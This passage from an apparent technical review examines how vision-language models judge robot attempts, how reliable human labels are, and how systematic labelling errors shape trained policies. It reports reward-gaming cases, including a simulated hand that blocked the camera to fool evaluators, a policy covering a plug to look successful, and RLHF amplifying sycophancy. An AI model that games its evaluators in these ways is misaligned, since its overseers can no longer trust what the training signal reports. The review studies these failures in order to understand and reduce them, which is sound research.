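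Zhan and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen3.8, a current model. They spread between 6 and 20 objects over a strip ten tokens wide and asked the model to count them. It was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% of the time with ten objects, and never with more. A linear classifier given the same tokens got every count right. The classifier only had to choose among seven possible counts and may have relied on how crowded the strip was, but the tokens clearly contained enough information to tell apart strips that Qwen3.8 could not count.

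The closest evidence from robots comes from the training of RoboJev, in which Chen froze the vision encoder and trained only the language model on robot attempts. Balanced accuracy on the same pictures of the SO-101 arm rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. The encoder's features did not change, so they must have contained information that the original model failed to use.

More than half of this seven-point gain could have come from a better-placed cut-off rather than better use of the picture. The AUROC rose from 0.979 to 0.993, and by the earlier formula the original model could have reached about 92.5% with the best cut-off. The training didn't help in other laboratories, where the AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.890.

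### BabyVision and the size of the picture

Neuropsychologists use standard tests to work out which part of a patient's vision is impaired. In late 2024, researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 visual tasks, 29 of them from these standard tests and the rest from experimental psychology. They published the results in April 2025. Each model scored more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults on 16 to 18 of the tasks. Clinicians would consider a score that low a significant impairment.

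The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They named ordinary objects about as well as people or better, but they did badly at comparing simple lines and shapes and at handling overlap. This resembles the error of a judge that recognises the grapes and the gripper but can't tell whether the gripper is holding the grapes. The pattern doesn't identify the cause, because the encoder, the language model or the training data could each produce it.

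*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen who built RoboJev) tested newer models in January 2026 on 388 puzzles that need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical figures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 49.7% of the puzzles and GPT-5.2 solved 34.4%, while adults solved 94.1%.

One proposed explanation is that models turn shapes into words and lose the exact outline. In one puzzle, Gemini had to find the piece that fitted a hole. In its written reasoning, it compared the pieces by features such as a "shoulder" and a "neck", and it chose the wrong one. This explanation is based on reading such reasoning, not on an experiment that changed how a model handles shapes.

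Zhan and colleagues did run an experiment, and it produced the newest BabyVision scores. They changed the size of each picture before it reached the model, according to how much fine structure it contained. If a pattern repeats *f* times per pixel, a token is *p* pixels wide and the picture is enlarged *s* times, then

$$\text{light-dark pairs per token} = \frac{p f}{s}$$

so doubling the width and height halves the number of pairs per token, at the cost of four times as many tokens. In a further test, the models could also zoom in on parts of the resized picture.

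| Model (November 2026) | Usual picture size | Adjusted size | Adjusted size and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1% | 74.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 60.1% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 48.5% | 59.4% |

For Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8, resizing the pictures alone closed about half the gap between these models and adults. Resizing added nothing to the scene and left the models unchanged, so this is causal evidence that they get many answers wrong because of how pictures are usually presented. Some of what looked like a missing visual skill in January may therefore have been an effect of picture size.

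The experiment doesn't show which stage benefits from a larger picture. Enlarging a picture makes its details larger relative to the tokens, which should help the encoder, and spreads objects over more tokens, which may help the language model. Larger pictures also don't always raise scores. On a group of five tests, Kimi-K3 scored 78.7% when every picture took up about 2,048 tokens and 73.6% at 5,120. No one has shown the same gain for models that judge robots, and on FailBench, Gemma did no better with enlarged crops than with crops at their original size.

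Close-ups can also cause errors, because a model may not recognize where they fit in the whole scene. In a test on only 50 BabyVision pictures, Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3.8 an enlarged detail and asked it to locate the detail in the whole scene. It succeeded 40% to 58% of the time with the close-up alone and 72% of the time when it also had the complete picture. A wrist camera produces similar close-ups, which a judge may fail to match to the main view.

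Telling a model where to look doesn't always correct its errors. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh et al., 2025) asked models how one object in a photograph differed from the others around it, for instance in colour or size. GPT-4o scored 47.6 out of 100 without help, 47.3 when the question gave the object's coordinates, and 42.6 when a red box marked it. Finding the object was evidently not the difficulty for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

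The strongest models have improved greatly since then. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 benchmarks, including BabyVision, and grouped the scores by ability. The model matched people at spatial reasoning about flat pictures (96.0 against 95.8) but did worse at telling fine details apart (86.1 against 96.5). There appear to be no separate BabyVision scores for GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

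Models that are only slightly older still do poorly on other tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96%.

### Does an unclear attempt pass as a success?

A model could also register a detail correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Navasardyan and colleagues suspect this after reading the reasoning Gemma wrote before its answers. Gemma often described a detail as uncertain and then labelled the attempt a success. When a robot failed to stack one object on another, Gemma wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." They conclude that Gemma requires proof before it labels an attempt a failure. The apple that Gemma reported in an empty bowl could be another example, or it could be a visual error.

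Gemma's wrong answers also came with longer reasoning, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464 for its right ones. Navasardyan and colleagues infer that the errors don't come from too little reasoning on the harder attempts. But hard attempts probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the comparison can't show how more reasoning about the same attempt would affect accuracy.

More reasoning has improved scores in some experiments but not in others. In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons at length did slightly worse on their shape tests than the ordinary version (71.6% versus 72.8%). On BabyVision, with resizing and zoom, Kimi-K3 scored 58.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.8% at its highest.

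If judges lean toward success, they should pass failures more often than they reject successes. FailBench's published scores don't separate the two errors, but its overlap figures allow an estimate. Because of its habit of answering "failure", RoboFAC-7B's errors are almost all successes, about 980 of the 1,021. Another judge shares many errors with it only if that judge also rejects many successes:

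$$\text{overlap} \approx \frac{\text{successes rejected}}{980 + \text{failures passed}}$$

Together with each judge's balanced accuracy over all the attempts, this gives the following estimates, which could be off by a few points.

| Judge | Overlap with RoboFAC-7B | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.15 | 41% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.11 | 37% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 33% | 33% |
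| Gemma-4-31B | 0.28 | 16% | 32% |

Qwen and Gemini lean toward judging attempts successful, and GPT-4o leans neither way. The evidence for the lean toward success came from Gemma's reasoning, but Gemma rejects successes about twice as often as it passes failures. Gemma may still assume that unclear attempts succeeded, but then some other cause must make it reject a third of the successes. The examples that Navasardyan and colleagues describe are all failures that a judge passed, so they don't show what the other cause is.

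The direction of a model's bias also depends on the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "No" when asked whether two circles that were close together touched or overlapped. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-4V to describe anything undesirable in household videos, it found fault with almost every one. Neither result fits a general tendency to answer "yes" or to approve.

Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that a familiar pattern can override what is in the picture. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more overlapping circles, it answered "5" in 99.7% of cases, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute to the five rings of the Olympic logo. The models gave that answer much less often when pentagons replaced the circles, which is experimental evidence for the claim. A robot reaching for a drawer handle may also be a familiar pattern, one that usually ends with an open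 drawer, as Lee and colleagues suggested for the drawer that stayed shut. Nobody appears to have tested this by making the action less familiar while keeping the outcome the same.

### Too few failures to learn from

Robot datasets contain few failures, which may bias models toward judging that a robot succeeded. The part of RH20T that Navasardyan and colleagues drew from had 838 failures and 11,633 successes, and about one in nine of the REASSEMBLE actions failed. For RoboJev, Chen took 4,144 attempts from the DROID dataset, all successful. He made extra failures by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

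A model that learned from such data would have good reason to expect success. In the RH20T recordings, the odds are about 14 to 1. Suppose that the gripper looks slightly open at the end, and that this is five times as common after a failure as after a success. The odds become

$$14 \times \frac{1}{5} = 2.8$$

to 1, still in favour of success. On a benchmark with equal numbers of failures and successes, the same evidence should lead to the answer "failure", which would be right five times out of six. A lean that causes errors on FailBench could therefore be sensible on the data that produced it.

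This remains a conjecture because developers of general-purpose models rarely publish how many robot failures their training data contain, and these models also learn from much data other than robot recordings.

Training data may explain why ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B, two judges trained specifically on failures, answer "failure" so often. The test set built by ViFailback-8B's developers has 445 failures and 55 successes. If both models' training data had a similar mix, they may have learned to expect the more common outcome. Training on failures can evidently also make a judge worse at telling failures from successes. On FailBench, ViFailback-8B's balanced accuracy was 0.59, while the version of Qwen3-VL-8B it started from scored 0.68 under the same conditions.

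The mix of failures and successes can't fully explain these errors. The two Guardian test sets in FailBench have almost equal numbers of each, yet the Guardian model caught only 9 of the 30 REFLECT failures. The overlap estimate suggests that it passes about two thirds of all failures in FailBench and rejects about a tenth of the successes.

Uncertainty does not seem to push every judge toward predicting success. In unfamiliar laboratories, RoboJev's probabilities of success were often too low, even though Chen had weighted failures and successes to reduce the imbalance within each source of training data.

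Part of this error may come from the tests' different success rates. Successes make up 41% of the SO-101 attempts, where RoboJev's probabilities are accurate, and 57% of the attempts in the other test, so the odds of success are about 1.9 times as high in the other test. If the visual evidence is equally strong, an attempt that should get a probability of 50% in the SO-101 test should get about 65% in the other. RoboJev has no way to adjust its probabilities for this difference.

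Researchers could test the scarcity explanation directly by training two copies of one judge on the same tasks, with failures making up a tenth of the examples for one copy and half for the other. If scarcity causes the lean toward success, the copy trained on fewer failures should judge more of the unclear failures as successes.

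## Do human teachers make the same errors?

Most of the scores so far compare a model's label with a person's and count every difference as the model's mistake. This assumes that people rarely make these errors, which few studies have checked. It also matters where the person was, because someone standing beside the robot can lean over and look again, while someone watching a recording can see only what the camera caught.

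### Beside the robot or in front of a screen

Some of FailBench's labels come from people who were with the robot. Navasardyan and colleagues took the RH20T labels from the operator who recorded each attempt, and the ArmnetBench labels from an operator on site. The models received only the recordings. When a model disagrees with one of these labels, it may have missed something in the video, or the operator may have seen something the video doesn't show.

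Being able to move helps a great deal. Suppose a gripper hangs 10 centimetres in front of an object that is a metre away from the viewer, so that it seems to touch the object. If the viewer's head moves 10 centimetres sideways, the gripper shifts against the object by

$$10\ \text{cm} \times \frac{100 - 90}{90} \approx 1.1\ \text{cm}$$

and the illusion is gone. Eyesight is also sharper than most recordings. The 2-millimetre gap that filled about 2 pixels in the earlier example spans about 7 arcminutes at a distance of one metre, and normal vision can resolve about 1.

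Little evidence exists on how often people watching on a screen misjudge the outcome as a result. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of endoscopic robots, compared the outcome recorded during each trial with the rating of an evaluator who watched the video. The two agreed on all 546 videos, which suggests a true disagreement rate below about 0.5%. Judging from video can therefore be as reliable as judging in person, presumably when the camera shows the outcome clearly. No similar comparison seems to exist for grasping or assembly, where it would be most useful.

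### People and models on the same videos

Lee and colleagues write that leading models make simple mistakes that are "easy for humans to catch". This is plausible for the drawer that stayed shut, but they didn't measure it. To check their benchmark, one person per example only accepted or rejected a proposed grade. This can remove bad labels, but it doesn't measure how often people would make mistakes if they graded the videos from scratch.

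No published study appears to have compared people and current models on the same recordings of whole robot attempts, scoring both against a separate record of what happened. The closest is probably *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which studied single movements. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robots and stated the aim of each movement. Human annotators and the judging models then received the same camera frames and stated aim, and decided whether the movement had achieved it. When the gripper closed on an object, the frames could include the lift that followed, which shows whether the object rose with the gripper.

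On 400 of these movements, about two thirds of them failures, GPT-6 Astra's judgments closely matched the annotators'. Agreeing on why a movement failed was harder. An open model that Du, Kuang and colleagues trained for this task chose the same cause as the annotators for 74% of the failures. They describe this as approaching GPT-6 Astra's accuracy.

This is good evidence that a current model can read such pictures much as people do. But the annotators' labels were also the answer key. If an annotator misread a picture and the model didn't, the model lost a point, and if both misread it in the same way, the model's answer counted as correct. The question was also narrower than whether a whole task succeeded, because the aim of each movement was known.

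In a small check on whole attempts, *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's judgments with human labels on 100 real recordings from RoboArena, 50 successes and 50 failures. GPT-5 received 32 frames from each recording and matched the human label on 78 of them. The paper describes these frames as the evidence a human rater would see, but RoboArena's evaluators run the policies in their own laboratories, so they could probably see more than the frames show. Some of the 22 disagreements may be attempts that nobody could have judged from the video.

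The disagreements also mostly went in one direction. The paper reports a correlation of 0.58 between the two sets of labels, which, with 78 matches, is possible only if 17 or 18 of the 22 disagreements were of the same kind. GPT-5 either passed many failures or rejected many successes, but the published figures don't show which.

### How well do people agree with one another?

The most detailed comparison of people and models, *RoboGaze* (2026), uses 914 robot clips produced by video-generating models. Some clips contain events that no real robot could cause, such as a hand passing through a cup. Human annotators marked every visible failure, with its time and a description. The scores below measure how well two sets of descriptions match, with partial credit for similar ones, and how often a clip without failures was reported as having none.

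| Who described the failures | Match of descriptions (out of 100) | Failure-free clips reported as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to reason step by step | 30.2 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the RoboGaze procedure | 66.4 | 91% |
| Senior annotators, compared with one another | 74.6 | 93% |

With the simple prompt, Gemini reported failures in four out of five clips that had none. GPT-4V often made the same error with household videos in 2024. The annotators rarely made it, so people and models clearly differ here.

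The first row overstates the difference in perception because the annotators had training and a list of 30 failure types, which the simple prompt lacked. When Gemma-4-31B received the list and the other background information in a single prompt, its description score rose about halfway to the level it reached with the full procedure. It also correctly reported no failures on 58% of failure-free clips, up from 11%. Frame sampling adds to the gap too, because 16 evenly spaced frames skip 68% of the failures in the long clips.

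People also disagreed about whether a clip contained a failure at all. The paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of clips on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. About 77% of the clips contain a failure. If each annotator found failures at that rate, chance agreement would be 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65, and the reported kappa of 0.74 would mean that they agreed on about 91% of the clips.

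The remaining gap between the best model and the annotators was widest in the categories where the annotators agreed least, such as whether the physics was plausible. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), which tests video-generating models on general scenes, similarly reports that its automatic judges and human annotators often disagreed on videos that also divided the annotators. Many of these disagreements were about where to set a threshold, such as how flat a mattress must be to count as deflated, so they aren't blind spots of the judges or the annotators.

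People can be consistent even about finer distinctions. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers watched videos of 908 successful attempts and sorted them into high, medium and low quality, with an inter-rater kappa of 0.85. To limit fatigue, they spread the work over 15 days and reviewed at most 160 attempts per session.

But high agreement doesn't make the labels right. If a camera angle makes an empty gripper look full, ten people watching that video may all give the same wrong answer.

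### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known case of this comes from an early experiment in learning from human comparisons, the method in which Wang and colleagues later replaced the person with a VLM. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work with DeepMind on simulated robots and Atari games. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

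One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object instead. This looked like a grasp from the camera's position, so it fooled the evaluators.

OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to estimate depth. According to the account, this addressed the problem, but there are no figures for how many evaluators were fooled or how many errors remained.

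The illusion is nearly the same as the one in the FailBench grape recording, and a single view limits a person as much as a model. If the clips ran long enough, more careful evaluators might have noticed that the object never rose. Otherwise, they would have needed another view or a depth cue. The evaluators could judge the grasp better once the picture changed, so the picture was the main problem.

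The case also shows that human teachers can make the errors described in this report. People mistook missed grasps for real ones years before VLMs began to judge robots.

### Sixty-five undecided clips

People can also be unsure what happened in ordinary recordings, where no robot has learned to exploit the camera. In the RoboJev evaluation, the person who labelled the 200 public videos found the outcome unclear in 65 of them (32.5%, with a margin of error of about 6 points). Chen scored the judges on the other 135, which were 60 successes and 75 failures.

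Leaving the 65 out is reasonable, because without an outcome there is nothing to score against. But it changes what the score means. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 127 of the 135 correctly, or 94.1%. This measures how often the model agrees with a person who is sure of the answer. The accuracy on all 200 videos could be anywhere from

$$\frac{127}{200} = 63.5\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{127 + 65}{200} = 96\%$$

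depending on how many of the 65 the model would get right. If it did no better than a coin toss on them, its accuracy would be about 80%. Chen likewise warns against extending the scores to the whole collection.

The test can't compare the model with people either. The annotator's labels are the answer key, so the annotator scores 100% by definition. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed with those labels, and that person might have been able to decide some of the 65. The people who ran these robots probably knew how most of the attempts had ended.

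Chen lists several reasons a video may not show the outcome. The object or its destination may be out of view, which is common with wrist cameras, or the recording may stop too early. Chen does not report how many of the 65 clips had each problem.

### Which errors belong to the model?

An error is the model's if a person could have judged the attempt correctly from exactly what the model received. If the person would have needed the full video instead of the selected frames, the sampling is at fault. If even the full video wouldn't have been enough, but someone beside the robot could have judged correctly, the recording is at fault. Several cases from earlier sections are easy to sort this way.

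| Case | What would settle it | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Apple reported in an empty bowl | the bowl, visible until the end | model |
| Shut drawer graded as opened | the drawer front, visible in the video | model |
| Grapes seen from three cameras | two of the three views | model |
| The same grapes, if only the first camera had filmed them | a second view | recording |
| OpenAI's simulated hand | a depth cue or a second view | recording |
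| Toy monkey above a towel in the last frame | a moment more of video | probably the recording |
| Slip between two sampled frames | the frames left out | sampling |

It is harder to tell how much of the error on the assembly recordings comes from the models. People who knew the task board could apparently confirm most outcomes on video, which suggests that the models were the source of the errors, but those people already had a label in front of them. On the still-picture tests of hidden objects, people saw the same pictures as the models and did much better, so a large part of those errors comes from the models too.

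As models improve, unclear recordings probably account for a growing share of the difficulty in judging robot behavior, and model errors for less. On the public videos, Claude Opus 5.5 made eight errors on clips that a person found clear, while the same person was undecided on 65 others. Even if a second annotator could resolve half of those 65, more clips would remain in doubt than the model got wrong. A laboratory that films its robots in the same way may therefore gain more from a second camera, or a few more seconds of video, than from a better model.

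## Why does a repeated labelling error matter more than a random one?

A robot learns from hundreds or thousands of labels, so a single wrong one does little harm. Errors spread evenly across all attempts weaken the training signal, but the labels as a whole still favour success. If the same kind of failure is repeatedly labelled a success, training rewards that failure and the robot may produce more of it.

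### Errors that fall anywhere

Let *r* be the correct label of an attempt, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose the judge flips this label with probability *e*, whatever happened in the attempt. A success then gets a 1 with probability 1 − *e*, and a failure gets a 1 with probability *e*. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label}] = e + (1 - 2e)\,r$$

With *e* = 0.2, successes average 0.8 and failures 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but successes still score higher on average, as they do whenever *e* is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that failures score higher.

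More labels can make up for the smaller gap. The number of attempts needed to tell a better movement from a worse one grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the error rate. An error rate of 20% therefore requires about 2.8 times as many attempts as labels with no errors would.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on training language models with automatic checks, give a version with separate rates for the two errors. The gap then becomes

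$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Gemini 3 Flash's 0.77 on FailBench corresponds to a *J* of 0.54. If its errors were random, a robot trained on its labels would still get a little over half of the full signal.

Language models often learn well despite random errors. In one experiment from the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%. In a study with a fixed training budget and a penalty for departing from the initial model, random errors lowered scores by up to 31 points, though part of that loss may have come from other training settings. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that random flips can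 both slow training and make it settle at a worse result.

### Errors that fall on one kind of failure

Suppose the judge passes nine in ten near misses, such as pegs that stop just short of full insertion. Near misses then have an expected reward of 0.9, almost as high as that of successes. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that reward more precise but doesn't correct the error.

The policy can also change how often a repeated error occurs. If errors are random, a robot can raise its expected reward only by succeeding more often, but if they depend on what the robot did, it can also produce more of the failures that the judge accepts.

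Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker whose errors they could set. With correct rewards, the models improved from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly just slowed this improvement.

One of the checkers passed wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, an error much like accepting near misses. By about step 50 of 500, it was passing nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all answers then earned the full reward, so further training did little to make the models more exact, and their accuracy levelled off too low. The researchers then narrowed the error so that the checker accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker made fewer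 errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, so the initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage.

Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the final accuracy was 64%, compared with 86% for correct rewards. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began to write code that it couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Rare behaviour that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear even though the checker rewarded it.

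Early in training, robots often produce many near misses, which share most of their movement with successes. By analogy with arithmetic, rewarding near misses should make a robot stop improving rather than forget the task. But the analogy may not hold, because a robot has to find its near misses through physical movement.

### From scores to behaviour

A standard way to train a policy is to maximise its reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what this does to the probability of each outcome. Let π₀(*x*) be the probability of outcome *x* under the initial policy and π(*x*) its probability under the new one. Training then maximises

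$$F(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Solving the first equation for *r*(*x*) and substituting the result into *F* gives

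$$F(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new policy. The sum is another KL divergence, so *F* is largest when that divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps. Training therefore multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

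Suppose a policy's attempts are 20% successes, 30% near misses and 50% plain failures, and the judge gives them average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With 1/β = 2, the successes get a weight of 0.2 × *e*² = 1.48, the near misses 0.3 × *e*^1.8 = 1.81 and the plain failures 0.5 × *e*^0.2 = 0.61. Dividing each weight by the total of 3.90 gives the second row of the table. Successes get a reward of 1 in every case.

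| Judge | Successes | Near misses | Plain failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Near misses 0.9, plain failures 0.1 | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| All failures 0.4 | 45% | 20% | 34% |
| All failures 0.1 | 60% | 15% | 25% |

If the rewards are averages of yes-or-no labels, the judge that scores near misses at 0.9 passes 40% of all failures at the start:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.8} = 0.40$$

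The judge that gives every failure a score of 0.4 also passes 40% of them, but at random. Both judges have a balanced accuracy of 0.80, so they would tie on a benchmark that reported only this number. Yet near misses rise from 30% to 46% with the judge that repeats its error and fall to 20% with the one that errs at random.

The success rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because it nearly doubles even with the judge that favours near misses. That judge also becomes less accurate, though it hasn't changed, because near misses make up most of the failures after training. It then passes 70% of failures instead of 40%, and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.65.

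The rule also explains why random errors are easier to correct. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. This may be why *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trained language reward models on altered ratings, found that a systematic shift in the ratings did little harm while random errors lowered accuracy. Random flips also add a constant, but they shrink every reward gap by the factor 1 − 2*e*, so a researcher who knows *e* can recover the intended result by shrinking β by the same factor.

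No such adjustment removes the error on near misses. With harder training, their share rises from 30% to a peak of about 49% when 1/β is 3.3, and returns to 30% only when 1/β reaches about 12.5. The share falls only because the judge still scores successes slightly higher than near misses. If the judge scored both at 1, there would always be three near misses for every two successes.

Under a large penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts, which is 0.52 at the start of the example. Luo and colleagues use this condition to predict which robot failures training will amplify. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies it to language models that agree with a user's false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions tested, public reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed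 with the user than to answers that corrected the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

The rule describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. It also only shifts probability among outcomes that the initial policy already produces, but real training can produce new ones.

### When the labels are comparisons

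Preference labels can create the same problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers one attempt to the other:

$$r(\text{success}) - r(\text{near miss}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a judge prefers the success 55% of the time, the implied gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. At 95%, it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose training again starts with two successes for every three near misses and 1/β is 2. It then ends with about one success per near miss under the first judge and about 240 under the second.

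The formula gives the same result whether the judge rates the two attempts almost equally or can't see the difference and guesses. In both cases, more comparisons only make the estimate of the 55% more precise. If the same judge prefers successes to plain failures 95% of the time, the fitted rewards put near misses 2.74 above plain failures and only 0.20 below successes.

Discarding undecided pairs, as RL-VLM-F does, doesn't solve this. If the judge is undecided whenever it compares a success with a near miss, the reward model gets no direct evidence about the difference between them.

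Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the preferences fit the model, the direction of the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds, so the share of comparisons that a judge gets wrong doesn't determine it either. For example, if a judge favours the near miss 55% of the time in nine of ten kinds of pair and the success 99% of the time in the tenth, the average gap still favours the success, by 0.28.

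Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random and targeted errors on three simulated robots that learned to walk or run. They started from correct preferences and flipped 10% to 40% of them, either at random or on particular kinds of pair, such as those with similar movements. Targeted errors led to a lower final score than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons with 10% flipped, and in 16 of 24 with 40% flipped. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and the learning method was built to filter out random errors, which biased the comparison towards finding targeted errors more harmful.

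They also used VLMs as teachers, and repeated errors sometimes did less harm than random ones. In a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 46% of its comparisons wrong. The resulting policy scored −201, while random errors at the same rate led to −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the VLM's errors involved nearly identical pictures, and it hardly matters which of two almost equal pole angles a reward model scores higher. For a larger model that got 7% wrong, its own errors did more harm than random ones (−158 versus −22), but the larger models had only one run each. In a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm, the VLMs got 30% to 46% of comparisons wrong and none of the policies solved it.

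Labelling errors on pairs of similar-looking attempts are harmless when the two attempts are about equally good. But a near miss looks like a success and is a much worse result, so the same kind of error can do harm there.

### False positives and false negatives

Random false positives and false negatives reduce *J* equally, but they can affect a robot very differently if successes are rare. Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed and a judge selects recordings for the policy to copy. If the judge misses 10% of the successes and passes no failures, it selects slightly fewer recordings, all of them good. If it catches every success but passes 10% of the failures, the share of good recordings is only

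$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = 34\%$$

The same 34% applies to a robot that retries until the judge reports success, however many tries it gets. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves a similar result for choosing among many answers from a language model: false positives cap how often the chosen answer is right, while false negatives mainly increase the number of candidates needed.

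In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, an early test of this asymmetry with VLM rewards, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in the games Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. Their VLMs turned the agent's behaviour and the instruction into lists of numbers instead of answering questions, and the reward depended on how similar the two lists were. Agents trained this way scored 41% to 49% below an agent that got extra rewards only for exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received some rewards for falling off cliffs.

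To separate the effects of false negatives and false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM with a correct reward and damaged it in two ways. One version left out some of the rewards for completed steps. The other kept them all but added a small reward of 0.1, given only once, at some other places on the map. The added rewards did more harm than the missing ones. The researchers also prove that false positives can raise an upper limit on how far a policy falls short of the best one, while false negatives leave it unchanged. A higher limit doesn't guarantee worse performance, though, and they acknowledge that the very sparse rewards in their games may overstate the harm.

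Later work on language models supports the asymmetry. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of models that grade their own answers, found that false positives did much more harm than false negatives at the same total error rate. The difference can be small when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code-writing experiments from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), with *J* fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

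A policy can often learn to avoid repeated false negatives. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then began to rise. A robot might similarly learn to move its arm aside if a judge rejected every attempt that ended with the arm covering the object. But if the judge rejects all attempts at a task, for instance because the object always ends up in a closed box, the robot is never rewarded and learns nothing about that task.

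### When the teacher sees only part of the scene

Some repeated errors come from the view, as when the simulated hand in OpenAI's 2017 experiment blocked the camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a policy learns from people who can't see everything. In their model, a person sees an observation *o*, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected value. The reward learned for an attempt is then

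$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

where *s* runs over the possible courses of events, *B* is the person's belief in each and *G* is its true value. Two attempts that look the same get the same reward, whatever happened in them. Given unlimited comparisons, training therefore favours the policy whose attempts look best to the person.

Suppose a robot trying to plug in a cable succeeds 30% of the time. If the plug stays in view, the labels are correct and the average reward is 0.3. If the gripper covers the plug, the person labelling the attempts assumes a 60% chance of success, so the average reward is 0.6. Covering the plug doubles the reward without connecting any more cables.

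If a sceptical person assumes only a 10% chance of success when the plug is out of sight, the robot gets more reward by keeping the plug in view, even if this requires an awkward grip that lowers its real success rate from 30% to 20%.

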